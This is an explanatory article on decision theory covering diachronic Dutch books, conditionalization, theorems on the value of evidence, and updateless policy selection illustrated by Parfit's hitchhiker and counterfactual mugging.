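# Diachronic Dutch books and updateless policy selection in artificial agents

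## Beliefs over time, bets and plans

Diachronic Dutch books and updateless policy selection are two subjects in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Both concern agents whose beliefs change between decisions. A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets, offered by a bookmaker at different times, that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered but that together lose it money whatever happens. Philosophers use such books to argue that an agent should revise its beliefs by one particular rule, conditionalization. In updateless policy selection, an agent works out beforehand what it would be best to do after each thing it might learn, then does that without reconsidering once it has learned something. Defenders of this approach point to cases where an agent that follows conditionalization exactly, and acts on the resulting beliefs, does worse by its own earlier standards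 than one that picked a plan and kept to it. The dispute began with idealized reasoners, but it applies to anything that has something like beliefs and acts more than once, including software whose memory other people can change between decisions.

### Credences and fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each outcome. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* describes the orthodox view as, in essence, the advice to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability.

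An agent's credences determine which bets it should regard as fair. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For an agent with credence 0.8 in rain, the ticket has an expected value of 80 cents. That is its fair price, at which the agent should be as willing to buy as to sell. (This treats money as a stand-in for utility, with every extra cent worth the same as the last.) Some sets of credences produce fair prices that guarantee a loss. The simplest example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, is an agent with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay $1.02 for a pair of $1 tickets, one on each, and is certain to lose two cents because exactly one ticket will pay out. This is an ordinary Dutch book, in which all the bets are offered at the same time.

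The more careful versions of the argument don't depend on actual losses, since an agent can decline to gamble and most people never meet a bookmaker of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one reading to Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument. On this reading, the Dutch book reveals a fault in how the agent values things, because the agent judges each bet fair even though the bets together guarantee a loss.

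The conditional credence P(H given E) is an agent's credence that E and H are both true, divided by its credence in E. Conditionalization, or conditioning, is the rule that an agent that learns E and nothing more should adopt its old P(H given E) as its new credence in H. For example, an agent might have credence 0.5 that tonight's forecast is for rain (E), and credence 0.4 that the forecast is for rain and it rains tomorrow (E and H). Its P(H given E) is then 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, so if it conditions on hearing a forecast of rain, its credence in rain tomorrow becomes 0.8.

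### A diachronic Dutch book, step by step

Now suppose instead that the agent has the credences just described but habitually underreacts to forecasts, so that on hearing that rain is coming it will move to 0.6. The bookmaker knows this. As Maher (1992) explains in *Diachronic Rationality*, a diachronic book differs from an ordinary one in that the bets are not all made at the same time. Here the bookmaker offers two bets this afternoon and possibly one more after the forecast.

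The first is a conditional bet. The agent pays 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and the bookmaker refunds the 80 cents if the forecast isn't for rain. By its present credences, the agent has a 0.4 chance of gaining 20 cents, a 0.1 chance of losing 80 cents and a 0.5 chance of getting its money back, so its expected gain is zero. The second is a side bet on the forecast. The agent wins 10 cents if the forecast is for rain and loses 10 cents if it isn't, which is also fair because its credence in a forecast of rain is 0.5.

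If the forecast is for rain, the bookmaker comes back and offers 60 cents for the ticket. The agent's credence in rain is now 0.6, so it regards 60 cents as exactly what the ticket is worth, and sells. In cents, the agent's gains and losses are these:

| | Forecast of rain, and it rains | Forecast of rain, but it stays dry | No forecast of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet at 80 | +20 | −80 | 0 |
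| Side bet on the forecast | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Later sale of the ticket at 60 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Together, the purchase and the resale cost the agent 20 cents if the forecast is for rain and nothing otherwise. The side bet spreads that cost over both possibilities, so the agent faces a sure loss, meaning a loss in every possible state of the world. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives the construction in general form. The loss always equals the gap between the old conditional credence and the credence the agent will actually adopt, multiplied by the credence in E, which here is 0.2 times 0.5. If the agent instead overreacts to the forecast, for example by moving to 0.9, the bookmaker takes the other side of every trade.

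*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) builds the conditional bet out of ordinary tickets. In this example, one ticket would pay $1 if E and H are both true, and the other would pay 80 cents if E is false. Each would cost 40 cents. The bookmaker can also add a bonus to each trade, so that the argument doesn't rely on the agent making trades towards which it is merely indifferent. With the conditional bet split in two, there are four trades, and a bonus of two cents on each makes them all look favourable while still leaving the agent two cents down.

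The same fault can occur even when the agent ends with a positive balance. If the agent is given a dollar before the betting starts, it ends with 90 cents in every state, though it could have kept the whole dollar by declining every trade. This is a forgone sure gain, meaning that the agent ends in every state with less than another available course of action would have given it.

According to Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, David Lewis devised the diachronic Dutch book argument for conditioning, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Skyrms argued the converse in 1987, that an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms and who updates by conditioning is safe from any such book.

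A conditioning agent is safe because it would still have credence 0.8 in rain after the forecast and would want 80 cents for its ticket, so the bookmaker gains nothing by waiting. More generally, any price the agent will accept for a bet after learning E is one it would have accepted this afternoon for the same bet conditional on E. The bookmaker therefore can't achieve more by spreading the trades over several days than by making them all in one sitting, and he can't guarantee a loss in one sitting for an agent whose credences are proper probabilities.

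The Dutch book argument against agents who don't conditionalize works when an agent's rule for departing from conditionalization is fixed in advance and visible to the bookmaker. If an agent has no rule and reacts to new evidence on a whim, there may be no earlier trade that the bookmaker can count on reversing at a profit. Skyrms concedes that the proof doesn't show that an agent must have an updating rule, only that conditionalization is the one rule of its kind that avoids a Dutch book. He also agrees that when coherence has drawbacks, an agent should weigh them against the benefits rather than always avoid Dutch books.

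### What the safety of conditioning rests on

The bookmaker must know no more than the agent does, because a better-informed bookmaker could exploit any agent. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow describes an agent with credence 0.6 in a claim who buys a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true. The agent then receives honest evidence against the claim, lowers its credence to 0.4, and pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on the claim's negation. It has spent $1.20 to receive $1, but it has done nothing wrong. Nobody could have planned this loss without seeing the evidence in advance, because the evidence might just as well have supported the claim, and then the agent would not have bought the second ticket. A bookmaker who had seen the evidence could plan the loss, but he would succeed because he was better informed, not because the agent updates badly.

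The things the agent might learn must also form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. Gallow shows that when they overlap, the conditioning agent becomes exploitable. For example, suppose a card is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and an informant will truthfully announce either "not blue" or "not red". If the card is green, both announcements are true and he picks one. An agent that conditions only on the content of the announcement will raise its credence in green from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever announcement it hears. A bookmaker can therefore buy a dollar ticket on green from the agent beforehand for about 33 cents and sell it back afterwards for 50. The agent can avoid this by conditioning on the fact that the informant made this announcement rather than the other one, since those facts do form a partition, but it first needs credences about how informants behave.

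Lewis also assumed that the agent never becomes certain of something false, but this assumption matters less. Rescorla considers agents that may be wrong about which evidence proposition is true, provided that the bookmaker makes the same mistake. He finds that the bookmaker can still use a modified Dutch book against any agent that departs from conditionalization, but not against one that conditionalizes.

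The agent must also forget nothing. Briggs discusses an example from William Talbott in which you know that you are eating spaghetti tonight, and that in a year you will remember only that you have spaghetti for dinner one night in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then fall from near certainty to 0.1. You could buy a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if you ate spaghetti tonight, then sell it a year later for 10 cents, even though you conditioned correctly on everything you learned. This may not be a fair test of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock argues that the bookmaker is again relying on knowledge you lack, because he remembers the first trade and you presumably don't (if you did, you could work out from the price what you used to believe).

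The last condition concerns the payoffs. Gallow assumes that the truth of a claim does not depend on whether the agent bets on it. Ordinary bets also satisfy a further condition that is easy to overlook. After a forecast of rain, the agent's payoff depends on the forecast, the weather and the trades it has made, but not on what it would have done if the forecast had been for sunshine. A payoff that does depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances is policy-dependent, and the proof that conditioning agents are safe does not cover it.

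### Policies and the people who keep to them

A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The underreacting agent's policy is, in effect, to buy the ticket, take the side bet, and sell the ticket for 60 cents if the forecast is for rain. One can judge a policy, or any step in it, ex ante (before the agent receives its information) or ex post (afterwards). This afternoon, the agent values the ticket at 80 cents if the forecast is for rain, so the later sale looks bad. The same sale is fair by the agent's new credence tonight.

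Agents can deal with a foreseeable change of mind in different ways. A naive chooser ignores it. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes such an agent as making a plan it believes it will stick to, then making a new one the next day. A sophisticated chooser first works out what it will actually do at the last decision, then takes that as given when making the earlier ones. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if some steps no longer look best when their time comes.

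Maher argued that a sophisticated agent will see the book coming and refuse the first bets. Skyrms replied that the bookmaker can still return after a forecast of rain and offer 60 cents for a fresh ticket, and the agent will sell because by then it thinks the price fair. Seen from this afternoon, that is a 0.5 chance of giving up 20 cents of value, an expected loss of 10 cents, which is the same as the sure loss from the full set of bets. Refusing the first bets means that the agent loses nothing if the forecast is dry, so its loss is no longer sure, but by its own reckoning it is no better off. If the bookmaker pays a small bonus on each trade, the agent will prefer the sure loss, which comes with more bonuses. A resolute chooser avoids the loss by deciding this afternoon to turn down any offer of 60 cents. Tonight it turns the offer down, because it doesn't let its beliefs, which are as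 strange as ever, set its prices.

An agent that practises policy selection compares whole policies by their expected utility under its prior, the set of credences it starts with. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, then does what that policy prescribes for whatever it observes. An updateless agent acts this way and never re-evaluates the policy with updated beliefs, whereas an updating agent conditions on what it observes and takes the action that then looks best.

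Decision theorists also disagree about how to compute an act's expected utility. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by the agent's credences conditional on performing the act, so an act counts as good if it would be good news. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and holds fixed the agent's credences about everything the act cannot influence. If one gene causes both a taste for coffee and a heart condition, and coffee itself is harmless, then drinking a cup is evidence of the condition but does not cause it. In the simplest form of evidential theory, this evidence is a reason to abstain, while in causal theory it is not. An agent can apply either theory to single acts after updating or to whole policies beforehand, so settling this dispute would not by itself settle whether to be updateless.

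With ordinary bets and no forgetting, an updating agent and an updateless one with the same prior have no reason to choose differently. Acting on conditioned beliefs carries out a policy that was already best ex ante, which I. J. Good's theorem on the value of free information helps to explain. The two agents can disagree when payoffs depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a predictor forecasts what the agent would do and gives a reward after one observation only to agents who would have accepted a loss after the other, as in the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. An updating agent that makes the unlucky observation sees nothing to gain by accepting the loss, so it refuses. Because it would refuse, it would have received no reward if it had made the other observation. If the reward is large enough, its policy was a poor one by the prior it started with. This isn't a Dutch book,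 since the agent need not lose in every state. Conditionalization still protects the agent from a sure loss over a series of bets, and switching to some other way of revising and acting on beliefs would remove that protection.

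## Theorems on when updating is the best plan

In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that an agent that conditions and maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and often expects to gain. The theorem addressed the puzzle of why anyone should prefer to act on more evidence rather than less, which A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier with the example of a racehorse called Eclipse (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the news that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that news and a good deal more. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it is hard to see why a gambler should favour the second. Good instead treated probabilities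 as an agent's credences. Leonard Savage had already proved the result in 1954, Frank Ramsey had proved it in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

### The value of a free test

Suppose an agent that takes a bet gains 10 units of utility if a hypothesis H is true and loses 12 if H is false. The agent's credence in H is 0.5, so the bet has an expected utility of −1, and the agent would rather decline, which has a utility of 0. Before deciding, it can run a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time whether or not H is true.

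After a positive result, the agent's credence in H is 0.8 and the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so it bets. After a negative result, its credence is 0.2 and the bet is worth −7.6, so it declines. The agent expects each result with credence 0.5, so running the test and then choosing is worth 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.8. Without the test the agent would get 0, so the test is also worth 2.8. The theorem concerns what the agent should expect before running the test, and the agent can still end up worse off for having run it. There is a 10% chance that the result is positive and H is false, in which case the agent loses 12 that it would have kept without the test.

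For the general proof, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results, and let V(a, E) be the expected utility of act a by the agent's credences after it conditions on E. An agent that acts without looking does the same thing whatever the result would have been, so for such an agent the act a is worth

P(E₁) × V(a, E₁) + P(E₂) × V(a, E₂) + …

This sum is the ordinary expected utility of a, grouped by test result. Let a\* be the act with the highest total. An agent that looks first picks the act with the highest V after each result. The first term of its sum is therefore at least P(E₁) × V(a\*, E₁), the second is at least P(E₂) × V(a\*, E₂), and so on. Adding these terms shows that looking first is worth at least as much as a\*, the best act available without looking.

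Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximize total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that maximizes that state's income. Separate regimes can't produce a lower total, because no state has a lower income under its own best regime than under the national one.

Looking is worth strictly more than not looking when no single act is best after every result. If the test were right only 52% of the time, the agent would decline after either result, so the test would be worth nothing. Ahmed and Salow count looking as "free" only if it uses up no money, time or opportunity and does not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. It may still affect the agent's beliefs about such events.

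Ayer's puzzle was about evidence the agent already has, while the theorem is about evidence it could gather. Torsell reports that Good answered by treating the agent's existing evidence as a record. Consulting the record is another free observation, so the agent should keep consulting it until it has read everything.

### Brown's theorem and the sum behind it

Good compared looking at evidence with not looking, while Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, assumed that the evidence will arrive regardless and compared ways of responding to it. The agent evaluates updating rules by its present credences and chooses one now, knowing that it will later maximize expected utility using the credences the rule gives it. As *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) states the result, conditioning always does at least as well as any other rule, and for some sets of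 available acts it does strictly better.

In the test example, an agent that updates by another rule can do worse than one that conditions. The bet is worth taking only if the agent's credence in H exceeds about 0.545. An agent that moves only to 0.54 after a positive result will decline the bet and forgo the whole 2.8. An agent that moves to 0.6 will bet and do as well as one that conditions, but it would do worse on some other bets. For example, it would decline a bet that wins 10 or loses 20, which has an expected value of 4 at a credence of 0.8, because at 0.6 it calculates the value as −2.

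Brown's theorem is really about policies, because an updating rule and a set of available acts together determine what the agent will do after each observation. Suppose a policy prescribes act a₁ after observation E₁, a₂ after E₂, and so on. A state w specifies everything relevant except the agent's act, including which observation the agent makes, and U(w, a) is the utility of doing a in w. The policy's expected utility is the probability-weighted average, over all states, of the utility of the act it prescribes in each state.

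Now sort the states by observation. Every state belongs to exactly one group, because the agent makes exactly one observation in each. Within the group E₁, the policy prescribes the same act a₁ throughout, and the credence in each state equals P(E₁) multiplied by the credence in that state given E₁. The group as a whole therefore contributes P(E₁) × V(a₁, E₁). Doing the same for every group gives

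EU(policy) = P(E₁) × V(a₁, E₁) + P(E₂) × V(a₂, E₂) + …

Each act aᵢ appears only in the i-th term, so the agent can find the best policy by maximizing each term separately. Since P(E₁) is a fixed positive number, maximizing the first term means choosing the a₁ with the highest V(a₁, E₁), which is what an updating agent does when it observes E₁. Acting on conditioned beliefs therefore carries out the best policy.

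The derivation also shows why such an agent has no reason to abandon its plan. Before learning E₁, the agent ranks the acts available after E₁ by P(E₁) × V(a₁, E₁). After learning E₁, it ranks them by V(a₁, E₁). The two rankings are the same, so it doesn't matter whether the agent chooses before or after learning E₁.

### Where the step fails

Suppose the payoff depends on the state and on the whole policy, so that it has the form U(w, policy). The agent can still sort the states by observation, and the expected utility is still a sum with one term for each:

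EU(policy) = P(E₁) × V(policy, E₁) + P(E₂) × V(policy, E₂) + …

But now the whole policy appears in every term, so the first term may depend on a₂ and the second on a₁. The agent can no longer maximize the terms separately, and this is the only step of the derivation that fails.

With two observations, it is easy to see what the updating agent leaves out. Suppose the agent considers changing a₁ to some other act, while keeping a₂ as it is. The effect on the expected utility of the policy is

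P(E₁) × (gain if E₁ is observed) + P(E₂) × (gain if E₂ is observed)

The second gain is always zero when payoffs depend only on the state and the act taken, because the agent never performs a₁ after E₂, but it may be large when payoffs depend on the policy. An agent that has conditioned on E₁ has zero credence in E₂, so it gives the second gain no weight.

To put numbers on this, take the same bet and the same test, and suppose that someone pays the agent a bonus of 8 after a negative result if, and only if, it would have declined the bet after a positive one. There are four policies:

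| After a positive result | After a negative result | Worth without the bonus | Worth with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Bet | −1 | −1 |
| Bet | Decline | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Decline | Bet | −3.8 | 0.2 |
| Decline | Decline | 0 | 4 |

Without the bonus, the best policy is to follow the test, and the updating agent does so. With the bonus, the best policy is to decline after either result, but the updating agent still bets after a positive one, because at that point betting is worth 5.6 and declining is worth 0. Under the prior, its policy is worth 2.8, while always declining is worth 4.

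The loss comes from choosing the act that looks best by the agent's credence in H alone, even though 0.8 is still the right credence after a positive result. Not every policy-dependent payoff causes such a loss. If the bonus were 5, declining in both cases would be worth only 2.5, and following the test would still be the best policy. The two approaches recommend different policies only when the bonus exceeds 5.6. The algebra would also fail at the same step if the policy affected the probabilities of the observations, because each term would then contain a probability that depends on all the acts.

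A bonus like this requires someone who can tell what the agent would have done, such as a predictor. Good's theorem has a similar weak point. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz locates it in the premise that learning something doesn't change the value of an act in a given state. For example, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense has good reason to refuse a free plot summary. One could reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act, or that the summary wasn't free.

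That reply doesn't help with another of Schwarz's cases. A psychologist works out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence about them, and puts $1 in that box. A third party then offers the agent a note that supposedly gives the dollar's location, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is accurate. If the agent ignores the note, it can expect the full dollar, but if it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory here.) The payoff after reading depends on what the agent would have done without reading.

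### Accuracy in place of payoffs

Some philosophers want to justify conditionalization without appealing to bets or payoffs. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, evaluate beliefs by epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to have certain credences when the world is a certain way. They prove that, under conditions they defend separately, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

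The proof for accuracy is the same as Brown's, with credences in place of acts. One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. After a positive test result, an agent that conditions has a credence of 0.8 in H. Weighted by that credence, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Using the same weights, the expected score is 0.25 for an agent that stays at 0.5, 0.2 for one that moves to 0.6, and about 0.18 for one that overshoots to 0.95.

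Unlike Brown's proof, this one assumes a measure of accuracy on which each set of credences assigns itself higher expected accuracy than it assigns any other. The Brier score has this property, but some other measures don't. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* supports the assumption with an argument from James Joyce. Any set of credences that obeys the probability axioms could be the only rational one to have, because an agent could learn that those numbers are the objective chances. A measure of accuracy shouldn't then give the agent a reason to switch to other credences. With this assumption, the result is stricter than Brown's, since a departure from conditioning lowers expected accuracy even when no bet on offer would reveal it.

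The sum over observations remains because the inaccuracy of a credence depends only on that credence and the state of the world, not on the bonus of 8. An agent that declines the bet after a positive result to get the bonus still expects a credence of 0.8 to be the most accurate. The accuracy argument therefore gives an updateless agent no reason to hold different beliefs from an updating one, and it has no implications for how either should act.

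### Consistent preferences and a perceived experiment

The results so far start from credences and establish which rule is best. One can also start from preferences and work out what they imply about the rule. An agent is dynamically consistent if its preferences after a signal always agree with what it planned to choose after that signal. More exactly, if it prefers beforehand to receive f rather than g when signal s arrives, with its prospects under all other signals held fixed, then it must still prefer f to g after s arrives.

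Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review a theorem that they credit Ghirardato with first stating formally in 2002. It concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility both before and after receiving a signal, with the same utilities. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule on some subjective experiment, which means the agent's own view of how likely each signal is in each state. The agent's preferences before the signal uniquely determine that experiment.

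The proof uses the same sum as before. When the agent compares f and g beforehand, the terms for signals other than s are identical and cancel, leaving a comparison by the old credences conditional on s. The later preferences can agree with that comparison for every choice of f and g only if the later credences are those conditional credences. If what the agent receives after one signal could depend on what it would choose after another, the other terms wouldn't cancel.

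The theorem makes it harder to say that an agent updates badly. Suppose an observer knows that a test is right 80% of the time and sees the agent move only from 0.5 to 0.6 after a positive result. If, before the test, the agent would have accepted bets conditional on a positive result at odds matching 0.8, then it is inconsistent and a bookmaker can exploit it with a diachronic Dutch book. But the agent may have thought all along that the test was right only 60% of the time. In Noor and Yang's model, an agent may put some weight on the experiment as described and the rest on a different one. An agent that gives one-third weight to the advertised 80% test and two-thirds to the possibility that the results are coin flips will arrive at exactly 0.6 by ordinary conditioning.

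Such an agent can look biased to an observer who trusts the test. If it starts with credence 0.9 in H, it will move to about 0.93 after a positive result and to about 0.86 after a negative one. These average to 0.9 when weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is, so it satisfies the martingale property, which requires its present credence to equal the average credence it expects to have later. If the test really is right 80% of the time, positive results are more frequent than the agent supposes and the average is about 0.91, so the observer sees the agent's credence drift, on average, towards what it already thought. To tell distrust from incoherence, the observer needs to know what the agent expected as well as how its credences moved.

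### Evidence that overlaps

Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it learns, but his result also holds without this assumption. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight, for example, might raise their credence that it is green only to 0.7. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) shows that free information still never has negative expected utility for an agent that updates in such cases by Richard Jeffrey's rule, which changes the directly affected credences and adjusts the rest accordingly.

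The partition assumption matters more. Ahmed and Salow take an example from Timothy Williamson about an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 52, an agent that glances at the clock learns only that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers two tickets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each and buys neither. If the hand is at 52 and the agent looks, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so it buys the odd ticket and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents, and the agent knows this beforehand.

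The proof goes wrong when it sorts the states by what the evidence leaves open, because the position 52 is compatible with three different pieces of evidence and so falls into three groups. One could instead sort the states by which evidence the agent receives, since it receives exactly one piece in each state. Only the position 52 produces the evidence "51, 52 or 53", so the best response to that evidence is to buy the even ticket. But an agent that responded this way would in effect be reading the clock exactly, which it was assumed to be unable to do. This problem is harder than the one in Gallow's card informant case, because the agent there knew which announcement it had heard.

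One could reject the description of the case and insist that agents can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow think this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. The agent's credence might also peak at the true position. With credence 0.8 in 52 and 0.1 in each neighbour, the agent would buy the winning ticket. But the problem still arises, at suitable prices, whenever the credence in each neighbour is above 0.25.

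Ahmed and Salow cite related work by Geanakoplos and Schoenfield. Geanakoplos traced failures of Good's theorem to faulty processing, such as taking a signal at face value, and also found conditions weaker than a partition under which the theorem still holds. Schoenfield argued that in cases like the clock, conditioning doesn't maximize expected accuracy. For example, an agent that looks at the clock ends up with a credence of 1/3 in the true answer to "odd or even?", for a Brier score of about 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have kept by not looking.

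### Risk and imprecision

Even with a proper partition, an agent may refuse free evidence if it doesn't evaluate its prospects as a simple average. Ahmed and Salow's example uses the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of preferences that expected utility theory rules out. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
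|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, and also prefer D, a certain million, to C. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, because A differs from B exactly as C differs from D. Suppose an agent with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same, as do C and D, so the agent no longer cares which of each pair it gets. If it isn't, A and C are the same gamble, and B and D are both a sure million. The agent will then switch from A to B if it prefers the sure million, or from D to C if it prefers the gamble. If it is indifferent, it could make either switch. So in at least one of the two choices, the information can only move the agent towards an option it now rejects, and it would rather not know.

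The payoff in each state still depends only on the state and the act, not on the policy. But D's value can't be split into a sum over the columns, because D is appealing for its certainty, which depends on the whole row. In the tax analogy, the government now cares about inequality as well as total income, and the regime that is best for each state may leave the country more unequal than the government would like.

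People disagree about whether this counts against the theorem or against the agent. A bookmaker could charge the agent a dollar to choose D without the information, though it could have had D for free. The agent seems to forgo a sure gain, and many take this as proof that its preferences are irrational. One reply is that the agent could never have had D for free, since it knew it would switch to C if it learned that the number was 11 or below. Both this reply and the failure itself assume a sophisticated chooser, since a resolute one could accept the information and still take D.

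Imprecise beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent's credence in some claim X is a range from 0.1 to 0.9 rather than an exact number. It is offered a bet on a fair coin, unconnected with X, that wins 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Before deciding, the agent can learn whether "heads" and X have the same truth value. If they do, its credence in heads becomes its credence in X. If they don't, its credence in heads becomes its credence that X is false. Both credences range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the bet's expected value now ranges from −6.2 to 8.2. An agent that judges bets by their lowest expected value will then decline. It can foresee this, so it expects to gain 1 by betting at once and nothing by learning first.

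Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise agents under the plausible decision theories for such agents. They add that much depends on how these agents should handle a series of decisions. In the coin example, a resolute agent could listen to the answer and bet regardless, a policy with an expected value of 1 under every credence in the agent's range.

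Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that holds in all of these cases. They advise an agent to make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, whether or not it ever learns the answer. For example, an agent might program a computer to bet on heads if it rains tomorrow and on tails if it doesn't. Two of the four possible programs place the same bet in either case, so the agent keeps its original options and gains two more. The best of the four therefore can't be worse than the best of the original two. With the unmarked clock, the agent could program a machine that reads the hand exactly to buy the right ticket, and gain 40 cents for certain. The reasoning also covers the bonus of 8, provided that whoever pays it responds only to the policy and not to how the agent came to have it.

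### Infinitely many choices

All of these arguments assume that a best option exists, but with infinitely many options there may not be one. For example, if an agent can name any payment below $10 and receive it, it could always have named a larger amount, so a proof that starts from the best act doesn't apply.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She may take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Suppose the first slice is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the whole apple is worth 1, and expulsion is worth −100. Taking any particular slice makes her better off, whatever she does about the other slices, because a single slice never turns a finite number into an infinite one. If she decides about each slice separately,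 she will take them all and end with −99.

Eve learns nothing between slices, so her beliefs never change. Her payoff depends on all her choices together, and she can't find a good plan by considering them one at a time. She can't choose the policy with the highest expected utility either, because she can always improve on a finite number of slices by adding another. She can settle on the first ten, which are worth more than 0.999, but only if she then refuses the eleventh.

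## Cases in which a predictor rewards the plan

Decision theorists mostly study policy-dependent payoffs through two thought experiments, Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. In both, an agent can get something valuable only if a predictor expects it to make a sacrifice later, when the sacrifice will no longer benefit the agent.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. She stops the only other driver and promises him a large reward for taking her home, which she can pay only once they arrive. She can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She also never does what she believes will be worse for her, and once she is home, paying will be worse for her. She therefore knows that she would break her promise. The driver can tell, so he leaves her to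 spend the night in the desert. If she had been disposed to keep promises even at a cost to herself, he would have driven her home.

Deciding to keep this promise would get her home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. As long as she knows that she never acts against her own interests, she can't decide to keep it.

In later versions, the traveller has more to lose. AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes one in which she is about to die of thirst and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the problem still arises if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the traveller values the change in her chances of survival at more than the fare.

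To put numbers on this, suppose that she values her life at $1,000,000, that the fare is $1,000, and that the driver forecasts her behaviour correctly with probability p, whether or not she would pay. If her policy is to pay, she gets the ride with probability p. If her policy is to refuse, she gets it only when the driver makes a mistake, but then she keeps her $1,000. Counting death in the desert as 0, the two policies are worth

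EU(pay) = p × 999,000

EU(refuse) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000

Paying and refusing have the same expected value when p, the probability that the driver predicts correctly, is about 50.03%, so paying is the better policy even if he predicts only slightly better than chance. If he is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000.

An updating agent in the traveller's position refuses to pay once it reaches town. It now knows that it has survived, so it is choosing between $999,000 and $1,000,000. The expected utility of its policy is the sum of two terms, one for being in town and one for still being in the desert. In an ordinary decision, the agent's later acts can't affect the probability of either observation. Here the probability of reaching town is p under one policy and 1 − p under the other. Refusing raises the value of being in town by $1,000 but makes getting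 there much less likely, and an agent that has already arrived ignores the change in probability.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the other case in 2009, in a post called *Counterfactual Mugging* on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed tails and Omega is asking for the money. The two policies have these results, in dollars:

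| Policy on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tails term of the sum is ordinary, since on tails the agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. The heads term is policy-dependent because it depends on whether the agent would pay on tails. An updating agent that has seen tails assigns heads zero credence, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay.

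Omega can also be fallible. If its forecasts are right with probability p, the policies are worth

EU(pay) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × p × 10,000

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (1 − p) × 10,000

Paying is better when p is above 50.5%. Omega needs to be slightly more accurate than the driver does because the payment is larger relative to the reward.

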